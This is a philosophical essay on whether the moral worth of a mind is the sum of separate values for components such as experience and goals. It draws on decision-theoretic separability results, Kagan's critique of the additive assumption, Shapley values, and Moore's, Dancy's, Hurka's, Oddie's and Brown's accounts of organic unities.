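The economist Gerard Debreu gave the classical answer in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. Suppose at least three components make a difference, and the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. The ranking can then be represented by adding up a separate score for each component if and only if every group of components is separable from the rest, meaning that trade-offs within the group never depend on the levels of the other components. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, call this condition mutual preferential independence. When it holds,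 the scores are unique apart from the choice of zero points and a common unit.

Separability of each component alone is much easier to satisfy. Wakker (1991) points out in *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures* that it holds automatically if a higher level of any component is always better.

In *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973) show the difference with their own preferences about where to live. They compare homes by whether they are a farm or a city apartment, whether the drive to work takes an hour or 20 minutes, and whether there is fast public transport nearby. Other things being equal, they always prefer the farm, the shorter drive and the transport. But they would choose the farm with the long drive over the apartment with the short one if fast transport were nearby, and the apartment if it were not.

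No sum can fit this ranking. The first choice requires the farm's advantage over the apartment to exceed the short drive's advantage over the long one, and the second requires the reverse. Someone might similarly think that agency and the capacity for pleasure always make a mind matter more, but that the capacity for pleasure is more important than agency in a simple mind and less important in a reflective one. The pair would then not be separable, even though each component would be.

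When there are only two components, there are no larger groups to test, and Debreu had to add the hexagon condition. Suppose experience and agency each have three degrees, 0, 1 and 2, and let (1, 2) stand for a mind with degree 1 of experience and degree 2 of agency. Suppose also that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, and that (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) are equally good. In any sum that fits these ties, each one-degree increase in either component adds the same value. So (2, 1) and (1, 2) must be equally good, which is what the hexagon condition requires. A person could consistently prefer (2, 1) while thinking that more of either component is always better. Both components would then be separable, but no sum of their values would match the person's ranking.

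These theorems require components with finely graded levels. Roughly, a component is solvable if, whenever one of its levels would make a mind better than another mind and a different level would make it worse, some level would make the two equally good. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that at least three components must be solvable if the theorem relies only on the separability of groups of components. Two are enough if the Thomsen condition, a stronger relative of the hexagon condition, also holds. Components that a mind either has or lacks will usually not be solvable.

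Checking the four minds by hand shows that any ranking of them in which both components are separable can be reproduced by adding a value for each component. With more components or more degrees, a ranking can have separable components and still match no such sum.

### From rankings to amounts

The additive view and the view that each component counts for more when the other is present rank the four minds identically: the mind with both experience and goals comes first, then the one with only experience, then the one with only goals, then the one with neither. Adding the values that the additive view assigns to the components produces this ranking, but goals contribute the same amount to every mind only on that view. The fact that a ranking fits a sum is therefore no evidence that the components contribute constant amounts.

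Smith and Dyer present their paper as an argument between themselves about this point. Smith first thinks that mutual preferential independence is enough to justify the usual additive models. Dyer replies that it guarantees only that some additive function ranks the options correctly. To also measure how much better one option is than another, the function requires a further condition they call difference independence, which means that an improvement in one component is equally large whatever the levels of the others.

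They illustrate the danger with a person who values a life at *q* × √*l* × *u*(*c*), where *q* is quality of life, *l* is its length in years and *u*(*c*) is the value of yearly consumption. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that ranks lives the same way. In that sum, the quality of life halfway in value between 0.2 and 1 is about 0.45. Starting from 50 years of life each time, the person would give up the same 40 years to go from 0.2 to 0.45 as to go from 0.45 to 1. But if an analyst asks the person for the halfway point, the natural answer is 0.6. An analyst who records that answer, scores the other attributes in the same way and adds up the scores may rank lives wrongly. Anyone who rates a mind's experience, agency and intelligence separately and then adds the ratings runs the same risk.

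The claims about independence therefore need different scales of measurement:

- **Separability** needs only an ordinal scale, which tells us which of two minds matters more. The same goes for the claim that a ranking fits some sum.
- **Constant contributions** need an interval scale, on which we can compare differences, as we can with temperatures in Celsius. Adding 10 to each value on the additive view gives 10, 14, 13 and 17, and the interaction is still zero. Doubling all the values doubles any interaction but never changes its sign, so an interaction of 3 is large or small only in comparison with other differences on the same scale.
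- **A sum of what the parts are worth** needs a ratio scale, which also has a meaningful zero. After we add 10 to every value, the mind with both components is worth 17, while the experience-only and goals-only minds are worth 27 between them. The claim that the whole equals the sum of its parts makes sense only if a mind with neither component has a worth of zero.

Some theorists doubt that comparisons of differences mean anything. Smith and Dyer quote the economist Mark Machina, who wrote that if someone asked him to compare the strength of two preferences, he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant". One answer is to use gambles. Suppose a coin toss will create either a mind with both components or a mind with neither, and another toss will create either an experience-only mind or a goals-only mind. Each toss gives each component a 50% chance of existing. The average values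 of the two gambles differ by half the interaction:

| View | Both or neither | Experience only or goals only |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Goals count only in a conscious mind | 3.5 | 2 |
| Both required | 5 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 3.5 | 7 |

In *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, Keeney (1974) uses indifference between gambles of this kind as the condition for an additive function. His components are the utilities of a group's members, but the mathematics is the same.

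An example from Winterfeldt and Fischer shows a weakness in the test. One gamble offers either a recent Porsche with $4,000 or an old Volkswagen with little or no money. The other pairs the Porsche with the small amount and the Volkswagen with the $4,000. They expect most people to prefer the second, because it guarantees a fairly good result. That preference might mean that money is worth more to someone with a bad car, or it might only reflect a dislike of risk. A choice between gambles over minds would be ambiguous in the same way, unless we assume that people should maximise average moral worth.

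### The multiplicative form

Decision analysts have a standard alternative to the sum, which they associate with Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. If the value *u* of the whole and the value *u*ᵢ of each component run from 0 to 1, then for two components

1 + *ku* = (1 + *kk*₁*u*₁)(1 + *kk*₂*u*₂)

Here *k*₁ is the value of the whole when the first component is at its best and the second at its worst, and *k*₂ is the reverse. Multiplying out gives

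*u* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + *kk*₁*k*₂*u*₁*u*₂

The last term is the interaction. A positive *k* means the components enhance each other, a negative *k* means they partly replace each other, and when *k* is zero the formula becomes a sum.

The view that each component counts for more when the other is present fits this form. Dividing its values by 10 gives *k*₁ = 0.4, *k*₂ = 0.3 and *k* = 2.5, and both sides of the first equation equal 3.5 when a mind has both components in full. If experience comes in degrees, the value that full agency adds is always positive, but it doubles from 0.3 for a mind with no experience to 0.6 for a mind with full experience. For a mind halfway up the scale, it is 0.45.

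Keeney derives the form from a condition on gambles. With three or more components, when a choice affects only two of them, the preferred gamble must not depend on the fixed levels of the others. With only two components, when a choice affects either one, the preferred gamble must not depend on the fixed level of the other. Smith and Dyer describe a derivation that doesn't use gambles. Given mutual preferential independence, it is enough that ranking improvements in a component by size gives the same order whatever the levels of the other components, even if the sizes change.

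Keeney also requires every component to add value at all levels of the others. This excludes the views that both components are required, that either one suffices, and that goals count only in a conscious mind. In the multiplicative form, one component can change the size of another's contribution but can't reduce it to zero.

Negative values cause further trouble. Suppose a being's welfare is 4*x* + 3*g* + 3*xg*, where *x* is how pleasant its experience is and *g* is 1 if it has goals and 0 if it has none. Having goals then adds 3 + 3*x*, which is positive for a happy being, zero when *x* is −1, and negative below that. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* shows more generally that, among additive, multiplicative and quasi-additive functions, only additive ones avoid reversing some preferences when value has no upper or lower limit. Someone who thinks that happiness and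 misery have no limits, and that goals always make a life better, must therefore choose the additive form of the three.

### Intensity and duration

Hedonism, one of the main theories of welfare in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, might seem to avoid these complications. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the one who lives it, so they have a single kind of value to measure. But a pleasure has both an intensity and a duration. On the simplest rule, its value for the being is the product of the two:

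value = intensity × duration

If a pleasure's value is its intensity times its duration in hours, a pleasure with an intensity of 2 is worth 2 when it lasts one hour and 6 when it lasts three. A pleasure with an intensity of 4 is worth 4 after one hour and 12 after three. The two extra hours add 4 to the value of the weaker pleasure and 8 to that of the stronger one, so the interaction between intensity and duration is (12 − 4) − (6 − 2) = 4.

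For positive numbers, the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(intensity × duration) = log(intensity) + log(duration)

In logarithms to base 2, the values 2, 4, 6 and 12 become 1, 2, about 2.58 and about 3.58, and the interaction is 3.58 − 2 − 2.58 + 1 = 0. Larger numbers have larger logarithms, so taking logarithms doesn't change the ranking. A sum can represent this ranking, and intensity and duration are both separable.

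But the logarithms no longer measure how much better one pleasure is than another. Winterfeldt and Fischer warn that this matters when people choose between gambles. An even chance of pleasures worth 2 and 12 has an average value of 7, which is more than the 6 of a certain pleasure. But the average of the gamble's logarithms is about 2.29, which is less than the certain pleasure's 2.58. A hedonist who maximised the average logarithm would therefore choose the certain pleasure, even though the gamble offers more pleasure on average.

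When intensity can be zero, no sum can reproduce even the ranking of experiences. A neutral experience is worth nothing however long it lasts, but a pleasant one is better if it lasts longer, so duration is not separable from intensity. Zero has no logarithm, and no other rescaling would help, because the problem lies in the ranking itself. Smith and Dyer's example, in which lives range from 0 to 50 years, has the same difficulty at 0.

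For pains, the ranking of durations reverses instead of tying, because a longer pain is worse. Intensity remains separable from duration, because a more pleasant experience is better at any duration above zero. For pains alone, taking logarithms of badness works as well as taking logarithms of value does for pleasures. But no sum of a score for intensity and a score for duration can rank pleasures and pains together, just as no such sum could replace the QALY formula.

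A hedonist can add up whole pleasures and pains, as Bentham does, but cannot value the intensity and duration of each one separately and then add the results. So even a theory with only one kind of value can contain quantities that we must value jointly.

A theory with several kinds of welfare good also needs a rule for how those goods combine. Sarch (2012), in *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure*, argues that the mathematically simplest theory of this kind fails, and favours a more complex one, the Discount/Inflation Theory.

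## Can a component's value be found by adding it or taking it away?

The numbers given so far for the four minds are invented. To find a component's actual value, philosophers mostly rely on two methods. In the isolation test, they consider what the component would be worth if it existed alone. In a contrast argument, they compare two cases that differ only in that component.

### Imagining the component alone

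The British philosopher G. E. Moore used the isolation test in *Principia Ethica* (1903), asking what value things would have if they existed absolutely by themselves. In a later book, *Ethics*, he defined a thing as intrinsically good if its existence would be good "even if it existed quite alone". Money fails the test because a banknote that existed alone could not buy anything.

Lee tests experience in isolation by imagining a world with a single creature that experiences slight brightness, and concludes that the experience is worth nothing. But every experience is some particular experience, just as everything red is some shade of red, so we can test brightness or a mild pain but never experience as such. Valence cannot exist without experience, so a test of pleasure alone is a test of both components, and we can't tell from it how much of the value to credit to each.

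Even a clear result for a component on its own doesn't settle what it contributes when combined with others. On the both-required view, each component alone is worth 0, but a mind with both is worth 10. Such a mind would be what Moore called an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. If Lee is right about the brightness, experience may have no intrinsic value in Moore's sense and still be necessary for the worth of a human mind.

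### The drowning cousins

Contrast arguments look better suited to richer minds, because they leave the rest of the mind in place. The classic example is James Rachels's *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), which describes two men who each stand to gain from the death of a six-year-old cousin. Smith drowns the child in the bath. Jones sneaks in to do the same, but sees the child slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. He watches the child drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. Rachels thinks Jones behaved no better than Smith, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. If most killings are worse than most cases of letting die, something else must explain the difference, such as the killer's motives.

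Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The two cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's.
3. If the difference between killing and letting die mattered in itself, it would make a moral difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that respect.

It follows that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. Rachels argues for the first two premises and leaves the third unstated. Kagan (1988) states it in *The additive fallacy* and traces it to what he calls the additive assumption. This is the view that the moral status of an act is "the net balance or sum" of the separate effects of the individual factors (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). "Moral status" here means how good or bad the act is, not whether a being matters. If killing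 always subtracts the same amount, then finding no difference in the bathroom case would show that the amount is zero everywhere.

Kagan has two objections. First, somebody could describe another pair of cases, just as well matched, in which the killing seems far worse. If the inference were valid, the two pairs together would prove that killing both is and is not worse than letting die. Second, nobody has explained why the factors should be added. If they were multiplied, for example, a factor could make a large difference in most cases and none where another factor was zero. Frances Kamm defends a similar idea, the principle of contextual interaction, on which a property can have different effects in different contexts.

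The third premise requires less than additivity. It requires a relevant factor to make some difference in every pair, but the size of that difference can vary. Someone who measures the difference in one pair and assumes it is the same size in the rest needs additivity. Someone who only wants to show that a factor matters somewhere needs neither the premise nor additivity, because one pair in which it makes a difference is enough.

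Scott Hill gives a pair of cases of the kind Kagan had in mind. In the new case, a third man finds his cousin already drowning and could let him die, but kills him instead. Hill judges this worse than what Jones did. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, he infers that at least one of the two intuitions must be mistaken, and that each side must therefore explain away the other's. That inference relies on the premise Kagan rejects. If killing can matter in one setting and not in another, both intuitions may be correct.

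The other premises can also be disputed. Hill points out that Jones could either kill the child or let him die, whereas Smith never had the option of merely letting him die, so the cases differ in more than one way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Richard Trammell objects that both men are so malicious that we may fail to notice a smaller moral difference between them. Kamm suggests a more sensitive test. She asks whether we may kill one of the men if doing so would bring the child back to life, and she thinks we may kill Smith but not Jones.

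Warren Quinn thinks the comparison measures the wrong thing. In his view, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die may be equally bad. He argues by analogy that it takes less to justify the police entering your home without permission than to justify a neighbour doing so, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse.

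### Contrasts between minds

All of this applies to arguments about components. For each of the five invented views from before, the table shows how much moral worth goals add to a mind without experience, and how much a conscious mind loses when we take its goals away.

| View | Goals added to an unconscious mind | Goals taken from a conscious mind |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3 | 3 |
| Goals count only in a conscious mind | 0 | 3 |
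| Both required | 0 | 10 |
| Either suffices | 7 | 0 |
| Each counts alone, and more in company | 3 | 6 |

A mind with neither component is worth 0, so the middle column also gives the result of an isolation test for goals. The right-hand column minus the middle one is the interaction. Adding a component to an empty mind therefore gives the same answer as taking it away from a full one only when the components' values are additive. Someone who doesn't yet know whether they are additive cannot work out one column from the other.

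So experience could add value to a richer mind even if a blob that experiences only brightness is worth no more than a stone. This fits the both-required view, on which experience adds 10 to a mind with goals but nothing to one without them. Chalmers's judgment that killing a Vulcan would be monstrous may show that goals matter in a conscious mind without pleasure or pain, but we can't infer from it what the same goals would be worth in a zombie. And even if a zombie were worthless, goals could still matter in a human being.

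Matching the cases is also harder with minds than with bathtubs. When we imagine a human being turned into a zombie, we remove experience, and with it pleasure, pain and conscious thought. We can learn from the preference for saving the human over the zombie what all of these are worth together, in a mind that keeps its goals. A worry like Trammell's also arises if we compare two creatures in agony, one with plans and one without, because the agony may so dominate our reaction that we overlook whatever the plans contribute.

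Quinn's point suggests that a contrast may also measure the wrong thing. We should give an hour's entertainment to a human rather than to a Vulcan, who would not enjoy it, but this doesn't show that the human matters more.

Contrast arguments have defenders, including Heidi Malm and Duncan Purves, and the method remains useful if we treat each contrast as evidence about one setting. Two components give four minds and four pairs that differ in a single component. Adding valence as a third component gives six possible minds and seven such pairs. A theorist who considers every pair can discover interactions instead of assuming there are none. But having to consider every pair removes much of the method's appeal, which was that one vivid pair could settle what a feature is worth everywhere.

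### Looking for features that add up

Defenders of addition can reply that critics have applied it to the wrong features. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, defends the view that a thing's total goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features, though he admits the view seems unpopular in both ethics and economics. He starts with the ultimate bearers of value, such as freedom from pain for someone who wants it for its own sake. Roger Crisp, quoted by Keeling, similarly thinks moral theory should look for the reason-giving properties that combine additively.

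This strategy handles some apparent counterexamples well. John Horty imagines deciding whether to go for a run. Heat and rain are each a reason not to, but together they may be a weaker reason, because rain makes the heat less unpleasant. A defender of addition can say that the basic reason is discomfort, and that heat and rain matter only because they affect it. In the case of the villains at the two switches, the basic reason to panic is that everyone is about to die.

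For minds, a defender of addition could say that on the both-required view the basic feature is consciously caring about something. That feature is worth 10, experience and goals are worth nothing apart from it, and the sum has only one term. This account resembles Roelofs's motivational sentientism and could be right. But it preserves addition by removing experience and agency from the list of basic components, so it doesn't help someone who wanted to value those two separately. It also needs support beyond the fact that it makes the sum correct.

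Keeling argues that the problem persists even among reasons that Crisp regards as basic, such as honesty and justice. Suppose a court asks you to affirm that you saw a defendant plotting against the state. You should do so only if it would be both honest and just. It would be dishonest if you saw no plotting, and it could be unjust if the state were illegitimate and the plot justified. Now suppose an examiner accidentally reveals that your grade has been swapped with that of a friend, who is in tears over the low mark. Telling your friend would be both honest and just, and either reason alone would be enough.

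Keeling's dilemma is that an additive model cannot fit both cases. With the threshold at zero and absent factors counting against acting, a case with only one factor present has a total of *w*₁ − *w*₂ or *w*₂ − *w*₁, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the factors' weights. These totals are opposites, so if one is above zero, the other is below it. Neither total may favour acting in the court case, and both must in the exam case, which is possible only if both are exactly zero. If a tie is enough to favour acting, the model then gives the right answer about the exam and the wrong one about the court, and if a tie is not enough, the reverse is true.

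Replacing exact weights with ranges does not help. A rule that requires the total to favour the act for every set of weights within those ranges fits only the court case, and a rule that requires this for at least one set fits only the exam.

Another repair gives an absent factor a value of zero instead of a negative value, which fits the table of minds more closely. Adding the factors' values then works for cases where either factor is enough, but not for cases where both are needed. If each factor alone gives a total of zero or less, the two together cannot give more than zero. On this approach, someone who thinks that a conscious agent matters, but that the blob and the zombie do not matter at all, cannot hold both that worth is additive and that any positive worth is enough for moral status.

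That person could require a higher total for moral status. Keeling treats this as adding a bias to the model, and objects that the bias acts as an extra reason for or against, though we weigh no such reason when we deliberate. The objection is weaker for minds than for actions, because it is not strange to think that a being needs a certain amount of worth before it has claims on us.

### Fixed contributions without a sum

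A different defence gives up addition and keeps atomism, the assumption that neither the weight of a factor's contribution nor its direction depends on the other factors. Kagan's criticism leaves room for this, because his opponents assume both things and giving up either one would allow for interactions. On the both-required view, we could write a mind's worth as

*v* = 10 × *e* × *g*

where *e* is 1 if the mind has experience, *g* is 1 if it has goals, and each is otherwise 0. Having goals then always contributes the same thing, a 1 in place of a 0, whether or not the mind is conscious.

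This contribution is hard to define. It cannot be a fixed amount of value, because goals add 10 to one mind and nothing to another. Similarly, a rectangle's width can stay the same while its length changes, but the area added by an extra centimetre of width depends on the length. W. D. Ross's moral theory does not solve the problem. Ross held that features such as keeping a promise always count towards an act's being right, even when other features outweigh them. On the both-required view, however, a zombie's goals add no worth even though nothing outweighs them. Atomism without addition may be coherent, but it does not provide the fixed amounts of value that additive independence requires.

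### Averaging over the orders

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to assign each component an amount even when components interact. He published it in 1953 as a rule for dividing the gains of a joint venture among the partners. Build up the whole by adding its members one at a time, record how much each one adds when it arrives, and average the results over every possible order. With two components, the Shapley value of goals is

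½[*v*(goals only) − *v*(neither)] + ½[*v*(both) − *v*(experience only)]

On the both-required view, whichever component comes first adds 0 and the second adds 10. Averaging over the two orders gives each component 5, and the two shares add up to the worth of the whole mind. For each of the five views, the Shapley value of goals is halfway between the two columns of the table: 3, 1.5, 5, 3.5 and 4.5.

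On the both-required view, gaining or losing goals changes a mind's worth by either 10 or nothing, never by 5, so these figures are not the separate values that the other methods failed to find. The calculation also starts from the worth of all four minds, so it cannot help anyone discover that worth.

We also can't work out from the shares how much a mind with only one component is worth. Suppose a mind with both components is worth 10. Experience and goals each get a share of 5 whether both are required for any worth, each adds 5 regardless of the other, or either alone is enough for the full 10. But these views differ on whether a zombie matters and whether a conscious being would matter less without its goals.

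The shares even depend on how finely we divide the components. We could count setting goals and pursuing them as two capacities instead of one. If a mind needs both, along with experience, to be worth 10, then each of the three gets 10/3. Experience's share falls from 5 to about 3.3, although every mind is worth the same as before.

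## When components interact, where does the extra value lie?

On one view, each component has value on its own, and components are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. For example, experience alone might be worth 4, goals alone 3, and the two together 10. Philosophers disagree about where the extra 3 lies. It might belong to the mind as a whole, to one of its components, or to some feature missing from the list.

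### Moore's organic unities

Moore thinks organic unities, wholes worth more or less than the sum of their parts, are common. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he writes that the value of a whole bears "no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts". Two good things may be worth immensely more together than apart, and two bad things may be much worse. He thinks even things with no value of their own may form a whole of great value.

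Moore thinks that consciousness of a beautiful object has great value, while a beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little or none. The difference depends on the object as well as on consciousness, because he also thinks that consciousness of a dull object may be worth very little, even when there is nothing bad about the object. Suppose an unseen pebble is worth 0, an unseen sunset 1, seeing the pebble 1, and seeing the sunset 20. Consciousness then adds 1 for the pebble and 19 for the sunset, so the interaction is 19 minus 1, or 18.

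Moore denies that the sunset or the seeing of it becomes more valuable when the two come together, because he holds that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it. Inferring that each part of a valuable whole is valuable would be like inferring that each of two stones is two because there are two of them. A living arm might have no intrinsic value apart from the body, even if the body owes much of its value to having the arm. On the both-required view, experience and goals would likewise have no intrinsic value apart from each other, though a mind with both would owe value to having each.

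Such a part still differs from a mere means. If the laws of nature were different, we might get the same good without the means we now need. But no laws of nature could give us the good of seeing a sunset without the seeing, because the seeing is part of that good.

### Two routes to the same total

Moore distinguishes the value something has "as a whole" from the value it has "on the whole". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) sets out the calculation. If the parts have values *a* and *b*, and their combination has an additional value *c* as a whole, then its value on the whole is

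*a* + *b* + *c*

If a mind with neither component is worth 0, *c* is the interaction. For the mind worth 10 in the opening example, the calculation is 4 + 3 + 3. On the both-required view it is 0 + 0 + 10, and on the either-suffices view it is 7 + 7 − 7.

Hurka (1998), in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, calls this the holistic interpretation and contrasts it with a conditionality interpretation, which Christine Korsgaard has defended. Under the conditionality interpretation, parts can change their value when they enter a whole, so the whole needs no value of its own. In the mind with both components, experience might still be worth 4 while goals rise from 3 to 6, or goals might stay at 3 while experience rises from 4 to 7. Hurka shows that the two interpretations can always give the same overall value.

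Jonathan Dancy defends a view of the second kind. In *Are there organic unities?* (2003), he argues that even intrinsic value can vary with context. According to Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, Dancy also distinguishes the value a part has in a whole from the value it contributes there. A part can contribute less value than it has, so a whole may be worth less than the sum of its parts' values, but never more. If a whole seems worth more than its parts were apart, Dancy must say that the parts have become more valuable.

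Fletcher illustrates the two approaches with a man, A, who enjoys believing that B admires him. Most people think this pleasure is better if B really admires A than if B loathes him. The table uses Fletcher's values for the parts and the totals. The last column shows what the pleasure would have to be worth if its own value changed and the whole added no further value.

| B's real attitude | Value of that attitude | Value of the pleasure, if fixed | Value as a whole | Total | Value of the pleasure, if variable |
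|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Indifference | 0 | 5 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| Loathing | −5 | 5 | −10 | −10 | −5 |

### What still divides the two readings

Both readings give the same totals, so we can't choose between them by asking which minds matter more, or by how much. But they differ on what intrinsic value is. Moore thought it depends only on a thing's intrinsic properties. A's pleasure feels the same to A whatever B thinks, so for Moore it must have the same value. This also supports his isolation test, because if a part's value never changes, it is worth the same alone as anywhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* points out that the test is unreliable if Dancy is right, because something good in isolation may not be good in other conditions.

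Dancy also has to explain which part changes in value. When someone enjoys another person's pain, he can say that the pleasure is not good after all. The encyclopedia, following Campbell Brown, raises the question of why we should not say instead that the pleasure makes the pain worse. Moore can avoid this question because he assigns the badness to the combination. The same question arises for minds, since we cannot tell from the totals whether the extra 3 belongs to experience or to goals. Shapley's method would split it equally between them, but only as a convention. Someone who thinks that experience is what allows goals to matter has a reason to assign the extra 3 to goals, but that reason comes from their theory rather than the arithmetic.

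Brown, in *Two kinds of holism about values* (2007), sides with Moore, partly because Dancy's view needlessly gives the pleasure one value by itself and others in various contexts, while Moore's gives it a single value. Fletcher replies that Moore needs just as many values, because he must evaluate pleasure-with-admiration, pleasure-with-indifference and pleasure-with-loathing as three separate things. Fletcher also suspects that Moore's view changes what is being evaluated. When we learn that a punished man was innocent, we seem to revise our opinion of that same punishment rather than start evaluating something else.

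Fletcher seems right that neither view is simpler. Dancy and Brown both appeal to a connection between values and reasons but draw opposite conclusions from it.

A better way to choose is to ask what attitudes are appropriate. Moore thought that a vicious person's suffering is bad, but that the combination of vice and punishment is good enough as a whole to make punishment an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this fits our response to deserved suffering better than the view that the pain itself becomes good. On that view, we should feel simple joy at the pain, but the right response seems to mix satisfaction that justice is being done with sorrow at the pain.

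A similar question arises when a person permanently loses consciousness but unconscious processes in her brain keep pursuing her goals. Suppose her worth falls from 10 to 3. The loss is the same size on both readings, but they differ on whether her goals still matter as much as they did. On Moore's reading they do, and the loss consists of her experience and its combination with those goals. On a conditional reading that assigned the extra value to her goals, the goals themselves are now worth less.

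### Pleasure in poetry and pleasure in chocolate

Alternatively, the whole may seem to have extra value only because we have described its parts badly. *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka 2019) raises this doubt about theories of welfare that combine a subjective element, such as pleasure, with an objective one, such as knowledge. Derek Parfit suggested that what is good for someone is to have both, and that either might have little or no value without the other. Hurka calls such a theory radical if neither element has any value alone, and moderate if each has some.

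He asks us to imagine someone who enjoys a piece of chocolate while reading poetry they don't enjoy. This person has both pleasure and poetry, but surely lacks the special good these theories describe, which requires pleasure in the poetry. So the relevant part is a fitting pleasure, one directed at something that merits it, rather than pleasure as such.

Hurka thinks a fitting pleasure and its object can each have significant value without the other. Aristotle's beliefs about the laws of motion were largely false, but if he took pleasure in what he thought was his knowledge, Hurka considers that pleasure significantly good. Conversely, if Picasso had painted only for money, with no interest in painting for its own sake, Hurka thinks his painting would still have had significant worth. If both parts are worth that much apart, the value of the whole may be just the sum of their values.

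Defenders of a radical theory could reject both judgments. But Hurka's point about chocolate also applies to minds. A being might see occasional patches of brightness while a separate, unconscious system inside it makes plans and carries them out. It has both experience and goals, but someone who holds the both-required view would probably not want to give it a worth of 10, because its experience has nothing to do with its goals.

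Hurka thinks claims about organic unities are plausible only when the parts are related in some significant way that could justify the extra value. A mind's experience and goals might be related in this way if it experiences its goals as worth pursuing, or if it feels their success and failure. Anyone who claims that experience and goals enhance each other therefore has to explain how they must be connected, which a table of yeses and noes doesn't show.

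### Virtue, happiness and desert

Sometimes a new list of parts removes an interaction completely. The philosopher Graham Oddie discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Brown illustrates it with these values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness adds 2 in the first row and subtracts 2 in the second, so the interaction is 4, and happiness is not even separable from virtue. But suppose we replace happiness with getting what one deserves, which on this view means being happy if one is virtuous and unhappy if one is vicious.

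| | Gets what they deserve | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 2 | 0 |

Virtue now adds 4 in both columns and desert adds 2 in both rows, so the interaction is zero, even though the four situations and their values are the same as before.

Oddie proposes that value is additive if, under at least one division of this kind, the value of each case equals the sum of the values of its factors. A division must have at least two factors, every combination of them must be possible, and together they must be able to describe every case. Four cases allow three such divisions, each with two yes-or-no factors that form a two-by-two table. The values in a table add up only if its two diagonals have the same total, as they do for virtue and desert (6 + 0 = 4 + 2). So an additive division exists only if we can split the four values into two pairs with equal totals.

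The both-required view fails this test. Its values are 10, 0, 0 and 0, so however we pair them, one pair totals 10 and the other totals 0. Oddie calls this pattern absolutist and shows that no division makes it additive. The view that goals count only in a conscious mind has the values 0, 4, 0 and 7. If we pair the 7 with the 4, the totals are 11 and 0, and if we pair it with either zero, they are 7 and 4. No two yes-or-no factors make this view additive either.

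If neither experience nor goals ever makes a mind worse, a new division can add up only if the original one already did. For a new division to add up, the mind with both components and a mind with only one, say experience, must together be worth as much as the goals-only mind and the mind with neither. But the mind with both is worth at least as much as the goals-only mind, and the experience-only mind is worth at least as much as the mind with neither. The totals can therefore match only if both comparisons are ties. In that case experience makes no difference to any mind's value, so the original two components already added up.

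Redescription removes the interaction in the case of happiness because happiness sometimes makes things worse. Someone who thinks that experience and goals interact, but that neither ever makes things worse, cannot remove the interaction by replacing them with two other yes-or-no features.

Brown objects that Oddie's definition is arbitrary because it depends on how many cases there are. Five cases, for instance, allow no division, since five is prime. The same problem arises if Wilcox is right that goals-only minds are impossible, because only three minds would remain. On Oddie's definition, no values for those three could be additive, even though we can find scores for experience and goals that fit any values we choose.

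### Parts that always add up

Brown's own definition avoids this problem. He evaluates propositions, and counts one proposition as part of another if the second entails the first. So "it has experience" and "it has goals" are both parts of the proposition that a mind has experience and goals. These two parts overlap, because each entails the weaker proposition that the mind has at least one of the two. If we simply add their values, we count this shared part twice.

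Brown corrects for the overlap by adding to the value of *X* only the part of *Y* that does not overlap with it:

*v*(*X* and *Y*) = *v*(*X*) + *v*(not-*X* or *Y*)

The value of a complete description is therefore the sum of the values of its smallest parts. With four kinds of mind, there are four smallest parts, and each rules out one kind. Three of them are true of a mind with both components: it is not a mind with neither, not an experience-only mind, and not a goals-only mind.

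We can choose any values for the four minds and work backwards to the values of the parts. Let *S* be the sum of the values of the four smallest parts. Each mind has all of these parts except the one that excludes it, so it is worth *S* minus the value of that part. The values of the four minds therefore add up to 3*S*, so *S* is a third of their total. Each smallest part is then worth *S* minus the value of the mind it excludes.

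| Smallest part | Both required | Goals count only in a conscious mind |
|---|---|---|
| Not a mind with neither | 10/3 | 11/3 |
| Not an experience-only mind | 10/3 | −1/3 |
| Not a goals-only mind | 10/3 | 11/3 |
| Not a mind with both | −20/3 | −10/3 |

On the both-required view, the mind with both components gets 10/3 + 10/3 + 10/3 = 10, and each of the other minds gets 10/3 + 10/3 − 20/3 = 0. On the view that goals count only in a conscious mind, the mind with both components gets 11/3 − 1/3 + 11/3 = 7, the experience-only mind gets 11/3 + 11/3 − 10/3 = 4, and the other two each get 11/3 − 1/3 − 10/3 = 0.

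Brown proves that we can always do this, for any number of cases with any values. Additivity in his sense therefore never constrains the values of wholes. Experience even has a constant value in his proof. On the both-required view, "it has experience" excludes the goals-only mind and the mind with neither, so it is worth 20/3, as is "it has goals". Adding these and subtracting the part they share, worth 10/3, gives 10 for the two together.

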